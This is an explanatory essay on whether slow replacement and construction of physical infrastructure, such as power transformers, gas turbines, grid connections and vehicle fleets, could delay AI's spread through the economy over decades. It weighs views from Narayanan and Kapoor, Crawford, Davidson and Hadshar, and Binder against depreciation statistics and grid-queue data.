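# How slow turnover of physical infrastructure could limit the spread of AI through the economy

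## The argument that infrastructure will slow AI down

The infrastructure argument is that advanced AI will take decades to spread through the economy because the power lines, data centres, factories, vehicles and buildings around it last for decades and take years to build. AI models are software, so a company that has trained one can start thousands of copies within minutes if it has the computers to run them. But somebody has to make, ship and install every unit of physical equipment.

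METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how quickly the software is improving by tracking a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached as much as 27 hours.

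Large power transformers, which step voltage up or down where power plants, substations and big electricity users meet the grid, can take years to arrive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie surveyed American buyers in the second quarter of 2025 and found an average wait of 128 weeks, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. A year later, PwC analysts were quoting up to four years for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). In November 2026, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* still put the wait at more than three years in some cases. If METR's trend of doubling every 3.6 months held for 128 weeks, which is far from certain, the 27-hour horizon would double eight times, to three or four years of full-time work, before the transformer arrived.

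That comparison is a little unfair, because a doubling time measures growth while a delivery time measures delay. A factory with a long order book can still ship more each year than the last. The growth of a stock of machines is a closer match for METR's figure. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, write in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, twenty times as long as METR's 3.6 months.

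The software figure has critics too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and points to records from inside OpenAI and Google. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That is well short of a 27-hour horizon. Naam may be right that the charts overstate what AI can do, but the software would still be improving over months, while the transformer takes years.

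### Three kinds of slowness

Economists use diffusion to mean the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use across the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example of how use can lag behind availability. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models (ones that reason at length before they answer) to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. One product update removed that obstacle, but obstacles in physical infrastructure tend to last longer.

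The capital stock is all the durable equipment, buildings and networks in use. Turnover is the replacement of old units by new ones, usually given as a share of the stock per year. If van owners replace 5% of a country's vans each year, a new kind of van takes about twenty years to fill the fleet, however good it is. Owners can speed this up through early retirement, which means scrapping equipment that still works because running it costs more than buying and running its successor. They can also retrofit old vans, adapting them to the new technology.

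Discussions of AI and infrastructure often run together three sorts of delay:

- Slow replacement of old equipment. The owner of a working truck has already paid for it, and has little reason to buy another until the savings cover the whole price of the new one.
- Slow construction of new equipment. Here the buyer wants the thing, has the money and waits anyway.
- Slow change in organisations and rules. Staff need training, managers need to rearrange work, and legislators or insurers need to decide who pays when something goes wrong.

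Slow replacement and slow construction call for different remedies. Doubling a factory's output of transformers would shorten the wait for them, but it would not change whether a truck owner saves money by replacing a working truck. In practice, both can be hard to distinguish from slow institutional change. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite enormous costs. They present this as an example of institutions struggling to reform, though it could be mistaken for slow turnover of equipment. The infrastructure argument covers organisations and rules only where they set the pace of replacement or construction, as when a permit determines the year a power line opens.

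The lead time for new equipment, from order to delivery, consists of queue time spent behind other orders and build time spent making the equipment. Lead times for large transformers have more than doubled since 2019, according to BloombergNEF data cited in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). Building a transformer presumably doesn't take twice as long as it did then, so a good part of today's wait is probably queue time, which can shrink.

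### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Owners replace the existing capital stock slowly.
2. New infrastructure takes years to build.
3. Much of AI's economic value depends on new or changed infrastructure.
4. AI will not shorten these times enough to matter.

Therefore advanced AI will spread through the economy over decades and not years.

Slow replacement and slow construction are separate sources of delay, and either alone would support the argument. Owners who scrapped their old machines as soon as something better appeared would still have to wait for new ones to be built. Many owners would keep a ten-year-old truck for another ten years even if factories could deliver a new one within a week.

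The length of the delay depends on which of the two remains. Slow construction alone is more likely to cause a delay of years than of decades. A data centre that waits four years for a transformer is delayed by only those four years. Premise 2 supports a delay of decades only if suppliers can also make just a small share of the required equipment each year. If an industry's yearly output equals 4% of the machines now in use, and none of it replaces worn-out units, doubling the stock would take twenty-five years, even if each machine took only a day to make.

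How fast equipment makers can expand production matters more than the lead time on any one order. An executive at the transformer manufacturer Hitachi Energy told pv magazine that specialised machinery for a transformer factory can itself take two to four years to procure. An analyst at BloombergNEF added that, after a decade of flat demand, manufacturers are wary of adding capacity for a surge that may not last.

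The argument depends on premise 3, because if most of AI's value came from software running on existing computers, slow turnover of grids and trucks would delay only a small part of it. AI is clearly spreading very quickly in some software work. The median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. An AI company is about the most favourable setting for adoption, and even there the agents depend on data centres, which need chips and electricity. But using the agents didn't require rebuilding the office, whereas physical AI, meaning AI that acts through machines such as robots and self-driving vehicles, needs a machine wherever it works.

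So premise 3 may well be true of some industries and false of others. If it is, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that AI will spread unevenly. Whether the fast industries can then speed up the whole economy depends on how far the slow ones are complements to them, meaning that both are needed and more of one is worth little without more of the other. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that slow sectors will hold back the rest.

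The argument also needs premise 4, which is the hardest premise to test. The claims about replacement and construction describe the economy as it is, so researchers can check them against order books and official statistics. Premise 4 is about what much better AI would do to factories, building sites and permit offices. There is some circularity here, because AI can speed up construction only after it has spread to the people who do the building, and that spread may itself be slow. But AI would not have to reach everybody, since large gains in a few supplying industries might be enough to shorten waits everywhere else.

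"Enough to matter" also needs a number. The argument for slow diffusion could still hold if a thirty-year transition were halved to fifteen years, but not if it were cut tenfold to three.

In short, the argument needs premise 3, premise 4 and at least one of the other two.

### Who argues what

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of slow diffusion. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades", a phrase that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes as the starting point for an outside analysis. They divide the life of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, and split diffusion again into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by whole organisations and societies. Each stage has its own speed limits, which Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work,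 lays out with examples and ways of measuring progress:

| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding of researchers into the same ideas |
| Innovation: products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Last-mile problems; capability without reliability |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
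| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A rise in METR's time horizon belongs in the top row. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress in the lower rows would stay slow even if the top row advanced quickly, so a breakthrough in capabilities is not by itself evidence against their view. To illustrate how far the lower rows can lag, Narayanan compares an estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI with one that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures predate the agents of 2026, and the share of hours has very likely risen.

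Physical equipment hardly appears among these speed limits. The slides do list energy infrastructure among the things governments should invest in as automation increases, and they use the electrification of factories as a historical analogy. But Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about organisations and rules, so their work doesn't support premises 1 and 2. It does give a general reason to believe premise 4. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. This applies to a shortage of transformer steel at least as well as to a slow court. They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

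Jason Crawford reaches a similar timescale from history in *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), an essay for the newsletter Roots of Progress. The essay starts with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to come into wide use in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains, and two centuries after Newcomen's engine farmers were still ploughing with horses. Railways even increased the demand for horses for a while, because goods still had to get from the station to the door. Crawford notes that later transitions went faster, and guesses that the transition to AI will take decades.

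Most of the delays in adopting steam power, though, came from the engine itself. Newcomen's machine burned enormous amounts of coal, produced a back-and-forth motion that was no good for turning a millstone, and was far too heavy to cross a field. Farmers kept their horses because no engine could yet do the work. That delay came from slow invention, which METR's figures do not show in AI. Crawford also gave AI's "scant ability to plan or to fact-check" as a reason to expect a gradual transition, but much of that is out of date now that models can finish day-long tasks. Another of Crawford's examples, the electric motor, supports the infrastructure argument better. It took about fifty years to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and machinery around it.

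Davidson and Hadshar take the opposing view, but they agree that physical growth will start later than growth in AI's cognitive abilities and proceed more slowly. Data on physical tasks are expensive to gather, a complex factory takes longer to build than a model takes to train, and even a perfected humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions. They disagree about what would happen after full automation, a hypothetical state where AI and robots can do all the work that people now do. Robots could then build the factories that build more robots, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the robot population would at first double in about a year. They describe their work as a rough research note.

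Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches much the same figure from American industrial statistics. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, though electricity generation would need about four years for its first doubling. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that slow diffusion matters little because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and beside that uncertainty "a few years of diffusion is a rounding error". Binder also argues that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains.

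The comparison with labourers works well for jobs that existing tools can support, but less well where the new worker is a robot that a factory still has to build. The estimate of "a few years" is also the point in dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor would say decades.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring from different starting points. Narayanan and Kapoor count from the invention of a capability, and Binder counts from the point at which machines can do all the work. Twenty years of slow spread followed by yearly doublings would fit both accounts. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Binder also claims that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. That claim is too strong, at least for forecasts about the next decade or two, because slow infrastructure could also postpone full automation. Today's factories,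 with their existing backlogs of orders, have to build the first generation of robots, chips and power plants, and the two sides differ most over how long that would take.

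## How fast existing equipment is replaced

Premise 1 is that owners replace the existing capital stock slowly. National accounts are a good place to check it, because statisticians cannot value what a country owns without estimating how long it lasts. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a service life and a yearly rate of depreciation, meaning loss of value, for more than a hundred kinds of asset. These are some of them:

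| Asset | Service life (years) | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframe computers | none given | about 30% |
| Haulage firms' trucks | 10 | 17% |
| Light trucks | 17 | 19% |
| Metalworking machinery in vehicle factories | 14 | 14% |
| Metalworking machinery in metal production | 27 | 7.3% |
| Steam engines and turbines | 32 | 5.2% |
| Electricity transmission and distribution equipment | 33 | 5.0% |
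| Electric power structures | 45 | 2.1% |
| Factory buildings | 31 | 3.1% |
| Office buildings | 36 | 2.5% |
| Houses | 80 | 1.1% |

BEA has no entry for servers, which last only a few years, and mainframes are the nearest match. The 30% comes from a companion table, *Depreciation Schedules for Autos, Computers, and Computer Peripherals*. In that table, a mainframe installed between 1980 and 1994 was worth 17% of the price of a new one after five years, compared with 49% for a mainframe from the 1960s. The later machines presumably lost value faster because their successors were improving faster, not because they were more fragile.

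Depreciation therefore includes obsolescence as well as wear. BEA estimates depreciation from second-hand prices where it can, and a buyer pays less for an old lathe both because it is worn and because newer lathes are better. So the depreciation rate can be higher than the share of machines that owners scrap each year. A light truck loses about 19% of its value annually but lasts 17 years, which means owners scrap about 6% of light trucks each year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) similarly distinguishes depreciation from "deterioration", the decline in the service a machine provides. In its model, a young machine's value falls faster than the service it provides.

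Some researchers treat depreciation as turnover. In *Heterogeneous capital stocks and economic inertia in the US economy*, Chester and Jarvis (2022) divided the value of about 3,000 classes of American capital by their yearly depreciation to get a turnover time for each. The results broadly matched official service lives, though with large differences for assets that last more than 20 years. For light trucks this method would give about five years, which may be a fair measure of how long money stays tied up in a truck, but the truck stays on the road much longer. The estimates below instead calculate the yearly replacement rate as one divided by the service life.

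BEA used to publish a series more relevant to the infrastructure argument, called "discards", which measured the gross value of the investment that owners retired. BEA dropped it in the 1990s when it changed how it calculated depreciation.

The service lives are rough estimates. Most of those for equipment come from US Treasury studies from the 1970s to 1990s, and the one for houses comes from a book published in 1963. BEA holds most service lives constant over time. The economists who estimated the depreciation rates had no resale prices for transmission equipment, so they used an average from other assets. The companion table lists the value of a 13-year-old car as zero, yet the average passenger vehicle in the United States is now 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council.

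Statisticians in other countries also assume quite different depreciation rates. Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2022), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Capital and MFP Measurement to Asset Depreciation Patterns*, found that Canada, France and the United Kingdom depreciate buildings two to three times as fast as the United States does. Applying those countries' rates to American data would shrink the measured value of the private capital stock by up to a third. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in how fast buildings lose value, but Pionnier and colleagues warn that such assumptions are often based on thin evidence or old research.

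### From service life to turnover

Suppose that owners retire a constant share *d* of the stock each year, that the stock grows at rate *n*, and that every unit they buy from now on is of the new type. After *t* years, e^(−*dt*) of the old units are left. The whole stock is by then e^(*nt*) times its original size. Dividing one by the other gives the old type's share:

old share = e^(−(*d* + *n*)*t*)

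Half the stock is new after 0.69/(*d* + *n*) years. With no growth, that is about 0.7 times the service life.

At an annual replacement rate (*d*) of 3%, roughly the rate for transmission equipment that lasts 33 years, half the stock is new after 23 years. At 15%, this takes under five years. If the total stock also grows by 3% a year, the time at the 3% replacement rate falls from 23 years to about 12.

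Growth reduces old equipment's share of the stock, just as retirement does. Even if nobody scrapped anything, a stock growing at 3% a year would be half new after 23 years. If physical output doubled every year, as Binder expects after full automation, new equipment would soon far outnumber the old, even without any retirements. Slow replacement would therefore limit the spread of AI mostly in an economy growing at something like today's rates.

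The last part of a transition is much slower than the first. At *d* = 3% and no growth, the stock is not 90% new until year 77. Using an average depreciation rate tends to obscure this. Chester and Jarvis list climate-economy models that apply a single rate, somewhere between 2% and 10%, to the whole economy. Suppose half of an economy's capital turns over at 3% a year and half at 15%. At the average rate of 9%, the stock would be 90% new after 26 years, but it would actually take about 54, because nearly all the old capital left by then is the slow kind.

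The formula also assumes that a unit's chance of retirement doesn't depend on its age. At the opposite extreme, every unit would last exactly 40 years, and turnover would depend on the ages of the existing units. If those ages were spread evenly from 0 to 40 years, owners would replace one-fortieth of the stock each year, and half would be new after 20 years, compared with 28 years at a constant retirement rate of 2.5%. If all the units dated from a boom ten years ago, owners would replace nothing for 30 years and then everything at once. If the boom was 35 years ago, the wait would be five years.

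Economists call these repeat waves "replacement echoes." A technology can spread quickly if it arrives just before a wave, but if it arrives just after, the next wave may be decades away.

### How long cars take

Cars are a useful check on this arithmetic because American registration records show which models are on the road, and the dates when safety features were introduced are known. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) combines those records with data on which models offer which features, and uses past scrapping rates to project the results into the future.

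Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in model year 1995. Regulators required it on new light vehicles from September 2011. By 2023 it was available on 80% of registered vehicles, and the institute expects 95% in 2034, 39 years after it was introduced. For the first 16 of those years, carmakers could sell new cars without it. The remaining 23 are the time the fleet takes to turn over.

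Rear cameras are following a similar path. The United States has required them since May 2018. An estimated 57% of vehicles had one in 2023, and the share is forecast to reach 95% in 2040, 22 years after the mandate. The institute expects the share of vehicles without a camera to fall from 43% in 2023 to 24% in 2028, or about 12% a year. That is twice the 6% that a 17-year service life would suggest, probably because the vehicles without cameras are the oldest on the road and owners scrap old vehicles faster than new ones. A real fleet therefore doesn't quite fit either a constant replacement rate or a fixed service life.

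Rules about new cars can do little to speed up the spread of features through the fleet. In an earlier edition of its forecast, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) estimated that requiring various features on all 2016 models would bring forward 95% coverage by at most six years. Cars are also lasting longer, and the average age of American passenger vehicles has risen by about 10% in a decade.

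The feature closest to self-driving is adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which handles speed and some of the steering while the driver supervises. It appeared in model year 2014. About 5% of vehicles had it in 2023, and the institute doesn't expect the share to reach 95% until after 2050.

These dates are for technologies that make a car somewhat better, such as rear cameras, and hardly anybody scraps a working car to get one. Owners might replace working trucks early with driverless ones, since that would remove one of the largest costs of running a truck.

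### When it pays to scrap a working machine

Economists developed the theory of this choice, called vintage capital theory, around 1960. According to *Technological innovations, remanufacturing, and green accounting* (Albuquerque, 2017), Robert Solow started from the assumption that innovations have no effect until firms embody them in new equipment. Leif Johansen assumed that a firm can choose freely between techniques, such as more automation or more workers, before it builds a machine but not afterwards. Under these assumptions, a country's capital stock consists of equipment from different years, each piece with the technology of the year it was built.

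*Vintage Capital* (Boucekkine, de la Croix and Licandro, 2008) recounts a long-running debate over how much progress depends on new equipment. AI is hard to place in this debate because a machine that already has the right sensors, motors and computer can receive a better model overnight, while a forty-year-old lathe with hand wheels would need new hardware first.

Under Wilfred Salter's rule, an owner should scrap a machine that still works when its running cost exceeds the running cost of a new one plus a yearly charge for the new one's purchase price. What the owner paid for the old machine doesn't matter, because that money is gone either way.

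Suppose an old machine costs $100,000 a year to run, mostly in wages, and has no resale value. A new one that does the same work without an operator costs $300,000 and lasts ten years. Spreading a price *P* over *N* years at interest rate *r* costs *Pr*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*N*)) a year, or about $39,000 for this machine at 5%. Replacing the old machine therefore saves money only if the new one costs less than about $61,000 a year to run, 39% less than the old one. Running costs would have to fall by about 49% at 10% interest and 60% at 15%.

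The table gives the owner's yearly gain or loss from scrapping the old machine:

| Saving in running cost | 5% interest | 10% interest | 15% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$19,000 | −$29,000 | −$40,000 |
| 45% | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | −$15,000 |
| 80% | +$41,000 | +$31,000 | +$20,000 |

If an owner's old machine has worn out and another of the same type would also cost $300,000, any saving is enough reason to buy the new type. A technology that saves 20% can therefore win every new order even if nobody scraps a working machine. The turnover formula describes this situation, but it no longer applies when the saving is 80%, because owners then have reason to replace working machines too.

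Replacing a working machine saves money only if the new one cuts operating costs by a larger percentage than capital's share of its full cost. *Capital cycles and the timing of climate change policy* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2002) applies this rule to power plants. Capital makes up about a third of the full cost of a gas-fired unit, so a new unit has to cut operating costs by about 30% to justify replacing an old one. For coal, capital's share is two-thirds and the required saving is over 60%, which new plants rarely achieve.

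Slow construction can slow replacement, because a shortage of new machines raises their price and so the saving needed to justify replacing an old one. If a backlog of orders raised the price in the example to $600,000, the yearly charge at 5% would be $78,000 and the saving would have to reach 78%.

Rapid progress can also delay replacement. If the owner expects the new machine to be obsolete in three years, the yearly charge on $300,000 rises to $110,000. That is more than the old machine's running cost, so keeping the old machine would be cheaper even if the new one cost nothing to run. This applies mainly to progress in hardware, since better software would make a machine worth keeping for longer.

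Competition pushes owners to replace old machines, but only after rivals have installed many new ones. Once rivals have enough new machines to push the price of the product down to their own full cost, an owner whose old machine costs more than that to run loses money on everything it makes.

### What leads firms to close plants

Lempert and colleagues interviewed managers at nine leading American companies, including DuPont, Intel and two electricity producers, to find out what firms actually do, rather than what they ought to do under Salter's rule.

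The managers said that demand mattered most. They built plants to serve growing markets, and closed them when the market for a product disappeared or when several expensive repairs came due together. Rated lifetimes had little influence. Power plants are typically rated for 30 to 40 years, but about two-thirds of all plants ever built in the United States were still operating, including half of those built in the first half of the twentieth century. BEA's service lives may therefore be too short for some equipment.

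More efficient ways of making the same product seldom led a firm to close a plant. One manager said the company would scrap a production line for something "vastly superior", but called this "a low-probability event". New products had much more effect. An electronics firm replaced its main product every two years and bought new equipment each time because the old equipment couldn't make the new product. If this pattern holds, factories will replace equipment faster when AI creates new goods than when it only helps them make existing goods more cheaply.

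Budgets also slow replacement. The firms first paid for repairs and for anything that safety or environmental rules required, which took from 30% to nearly all of the year's capital budget. Other projects competed for the rest, so a profitable replacement could still go unfunded. Many firms also require an investment to earn back its price within a set number of years. In the example above, a five-year payback rule would require savings of $60,000 a year, about what a 15% interest rate would require. Firms may therefore keep old machines longer than their borrowing costs alone would justify.

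Closing a plant early can have other costs too. Campiglio (2026), writing about fossil-fuel assets, points to legal, institutional and political ones.

Firms can avoid some of these costs by retrofitting. DuPont opened a plant in Virginia in 1929 to make acetate fibre, and it was still running 72 years later. By then the company had stopped making acetate there, started making nylon and Lycra, replaced the original boilers and built a new Lycra unit. So an old plant can contain fairly new technology. But the site's power system still needed more operators and maintenance than a simpler one would, partly because of its original design.

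New equipment can also do more of the work than the age of the stock suggests. Lempert and colleagues note that utilities often keep old power plants to run only during peak demand. If new machines made up a quarter of a stock but each ran three times as many hours as an old one, they would do half the work.

Nine interviews are not much evidence, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the firms belonged to a business group concerned about climate change. The study also left out buildings and transport. The managers were mostly talking about gradual improvements, so their reluctance to scrap equipment is weak evidence of how they would respond to a technology that would cut costs by 80%.

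Companies that are reluctant to retire old equipment can change course quickly, as American coal power shows. Lempert and colleagues cite an estimate that only 20 of 886 coal plants had costs high enough to force them to close in the following decade. In the 2010s, cheap shale gas and tighter pollution rules led utilities to close far more than that. The same study reviews census data on individual factories, which fit this pattern. Firms invest in bursts, and the large bursts tend to come when there is a very wide gap between the equipment a firm has and the equipment it wants.

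Service life is therefore a good guide to turnover only when the new technology is modestly better than the old. A feature like stability control can reasonably be expected to take decades to spread. AI could easily pass Salter's threshold in jobs where wages are most of the running cost and the new machine is cheap. It could fall short where capital is most of the cost, as in a coal plant. Where AI passes the threshold, many owners will want new machines at the same time, and the pace of replacement will depend on how many the suppliers can deliver.

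## Why power grids take years to expand

Premise 2, that new infrastructure takes years to build, looks strongest for power grids. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years. A data centre takes one to three years, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). A company that starts its data centre and its power line at the same time may wait years for the line after the data centre is finished.

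### From application to supply

A large new electricity user first applies to the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new user on it. They check whether the extra load would overload a line or pull down the voltage, including when another line or a power plant has failed.

AI data centres complicate these studies because their demand can jump suddenly. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) cites a training site whose demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts (MW) in a quarter of a second. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, lists AI training among the loads that may need an extra round of detailed simulation.

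A facilities study then turns the findings into construction designs, equipment specifications and a schedule. According to RMI's *Understanding large load interconnection*, the customer then decides whether to sign a connection agreement, often with a large deposit. The cost is still uncertain. In New York, under National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections* (2026), the estimate is non-binding, and the final cost may be 30% higher or 15% lower.

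After that, the utility obtains permits and land, orders equipment, builds, and tests everything before switching on the supply. The study times below are ESIG figures for American utilities. The other times are global IEA figures, mostly from 2026. The cable times and the longest transformer waits come from an industry survey in the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*.

| Step | Time | Overlap with other steps |
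|---|---|---|
| Connection studies | 3–24 months | Developer can design the site and start building |
| Large transformers | 2–3 years on average, up to 4 | Buyer can reserve a factory slot early |
| High-voltage cables | 2–3 years, over 5 for direct current | Same |
| New wires on an existing line | 3–4 years | Developer can build the data centre |
| Higher voltage on an existing line | 4–7 years | Same |
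| New high-voltage line | 7 years or more | Utility can order equipment during permitting |
| Data centre | 1–3 years | Can go up during all of the above |

Some steps have to follow others. The study determines which upgrades the site needs, construction has to wait for permits, and testing comes last. But a buyer willing to risk a deposit can order equipment before the permits arrive.

Suppose a site needs a one-year study, a transformer that takes two and a half years to arrive, and six months of installation and testing. Done in sequence, these steps take four years. A developer who reserves the transformer on the first day gets power after three years. If the study finds that the site also needs a new line that takes seven years, the total is eight years, and getting the transformer sooner would not shorten it.

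Waits for a grid connection vary widely, in large part because sites need different upgrades. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years in many jurisdictions. American developers typically ask for power within two years, according to an insurance executive quoted in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### Queue time and build time

Most published equipment figures are lead times, which combine queue time with build time. If a factory finishes 100 transformers a year and has 300 on order, a new customer waits about three years, even if each transformer takes only a few months to build. A longer queue means customers have ordered more than the factory can make, not that the factory has slowed down.

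In 2025, buyers ordered gas turbines faster than manufacturers could make them. American buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW). The IEA estimates that other countries made up nearly 60% of the market, so worldwide orders came to roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, so those orders alone would take them more than two years to fill.

Waits for turbines have reached five years or more, and most of that time is probably spent in the queue. Part of the queue may not reflect real need. The IEA describes a "scarcity mentality" in which companies rush to lock in orders because waits are long, which makes the waits longer. Data centres are only one cause of the surge in orders. About 10% of the American orders were for turbines that would power data centres directly, though another 24 GW came from states where data centres already use a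 lot of power or are growing fast.

The longest waits for transformers in the IEA's survey have doubled since 2021. Unless transformers now take longer to make, at least half of today's longest waits is time spent in a queue.

BIC Magazine, a trade publication, reports that transformer lead times have hardly increased. It says they were normally 24 to 30 months before 2020 and are now as long as 29 months. The BloombergNEF data mentioned earlier also show a doubling, so the magazine's older figure is probably too high or refers to a different class of transformer.

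Queues for grid connections can grow much faster than queues for equipment, because an application costs far less than a turbine. By December 2024, large users in Texas had applied to connect about 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centres. By January 2026 the total was over 230 GW. Texas's record demand is 85 GW, so serving every applicant would require nearly quadrupling the system.

Many of these projects will never be built. MSI Economics, a forecaster cited by BIC Magazine, found that only about 5 GW of the 12 to 16 GW of American data-centre capacity due in 2026 was under construction. The Texas queue is therefore a poor guide to how much power AI needs, but real projects must still wait while engineers study the speculative ones.

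### The separate queue for power plants

New power plants also need grid connections, and the best-known figures on waiting times are for power plants, not data centres. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023 (Gillett, 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*).

The wait may have peaked since then. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 5.5 years from application to operation for plants completed in 2025, and 4.8 years for those completed in the first half of 2026. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose figures Osmonbekov cites, puts the 2025 median at five years.

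Engineering studies take up only part of this time. PJM, the largest American grid operator, now studies power plants in three phases. In the first cycle under this system, the system impact studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or about 15 months in total, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The median American plant took well over three years to get from an application to a signed agreement in 2025, according to Berkeley Lab data reported by the American Public Power Association. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers one operator and the second covers much of the country, but it suggests that projects spend more time waiting for engineers or decisions than being studied.

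By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they had applied to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, and 13% was operating. A withdrawal can delay projects behind it in the queue. If two plants were going to share the cost of a new substation and one drops out, engineers may have to recalculate what the other needs and how much it owes.

This queue can also delay data centres, although they are not in it. If new plants cannot connect, a utility may have no spare power to offer, even to a customer right next to a substation.

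### Why equipment and lines are slow to arrive

Only a few companies make large gas turbines. GE Vernova planned to reach 20 GW a year by mid-2026, and Siemens Energy planned to average 22 GW a year from 2025 to 2027. Together, that would be most of the world's current capacity. Both are expanding mainly inside their existing factories. Siemens Energy aims to go from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. At that growth rate, about 10 to 15% a year, output would double in five to seven years.

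Turbine makers, like transformer makers, are cautious because orders were weak for a long time before the boom, according to the IEA. Machinery for a new transformer factory usually takes two to four years to arrive. If the boom lasted only five more years, a manufacturer that ordered the machinery today would have one to three years of high demand before the slump. Customers who want more capacity could reduce this risk by paying in advance or signing long contracts.

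Factories also can't build up a stock of large transformers in quiet years, because engineers usually design each one for the voltages and layout of a particular substation. A new factory would not help much if it couldn't get grain-oriented electrical steel for the transformer cores. The crystals in this steel line up so that the magnetic field passes through with little loss. According to BIC Magazine, the United States relies heavily on a single domestic producer, and imports meet about 80% of demand.

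Skilled labour is scarce too. The same article reports that electricians' average hourly pay is rising by more than 7% a year as data centres, power projects and chip factories compete for them. American utilities also have little recent practice at expanding. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consultancy Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that the industry had seen little growth in demand for 25 years, after big expansions in the 1980s and 1990s left it with spare capacity.

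Transmission lines are slow to build because each needs land rights along its whole route, while a factory needs only one site. A line also often needs permits from several authorities, and it is useless if any stretch is missing. An Energy Central commentary on the IEA's findings lists scarce rights-of-way and long permitting among the main obstacles. Building more transformer factories would not shorten the permitting. In 2025, the IEA estimated that a new line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, so its 2026 figure of seven years or more is towards the top of that range.

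Equipment shortages could delay AI by decades only if yearly output were small compared with what the economy needs. Turbine output does not seem that small, at least on current forecasts. According to Osmonbekov, the North American grid watchdog NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW over ten years, or about 22 GW a year. American buyers placed a little over 40% of turbine orders in 2025. The same share of today's output would be 20 to 25 GW a year, roughly enough to cover that growth without any other kind of new power plant.

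This leaves out the turbines needed to replace retired plants, and new turbines also need grid connections. NERC's forecast is also 69% higher than the one it made a year earlier. If AI made physical output double every year, as Binder expects, manufacturers growing at 10 to 15% a year would fall behind almost immediately. But under forecasts close to the current ones, the equipment shortage looks like a delay of several years.

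### Is electricity scarce, or only connections?

Gillett argues that America's constraint is connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid, not a shortage of energy. Utilities build grids to meet peak demand, so grids have spare capacity for most of the year. But conventional rules require the utility to guarantee a new customer full supply at every hour, including the peak. A grid can therefore be unable to accept new customers under these rules even if about half its capacity is unused on a mild night.

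A flexible or "non-firm" connection lets a customer connect to the grid sooner if it accepts limits on its power use at certain times. Suppose local lines can carry 1,000 MW, and existing demand peaks at 950 MW but goes above 700 MW in only 200 hours a year. Under conventional rules, there is room for only a 50 MW data centre. A 300 MW data centre could also connect if it agreed to cut its demand to as little as 50 MW during those 200 hours.

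Even if it made the full cut for every one of those hours, it would lose less than 2% of its yearly electricity, and it could replace some of that with batteries or backup generators. The IEA estimates that an AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so this one would cost $12 to $15 billion. Its owner would presumably rather lose 2% of a year's supply than leave the whole site idle for several years.

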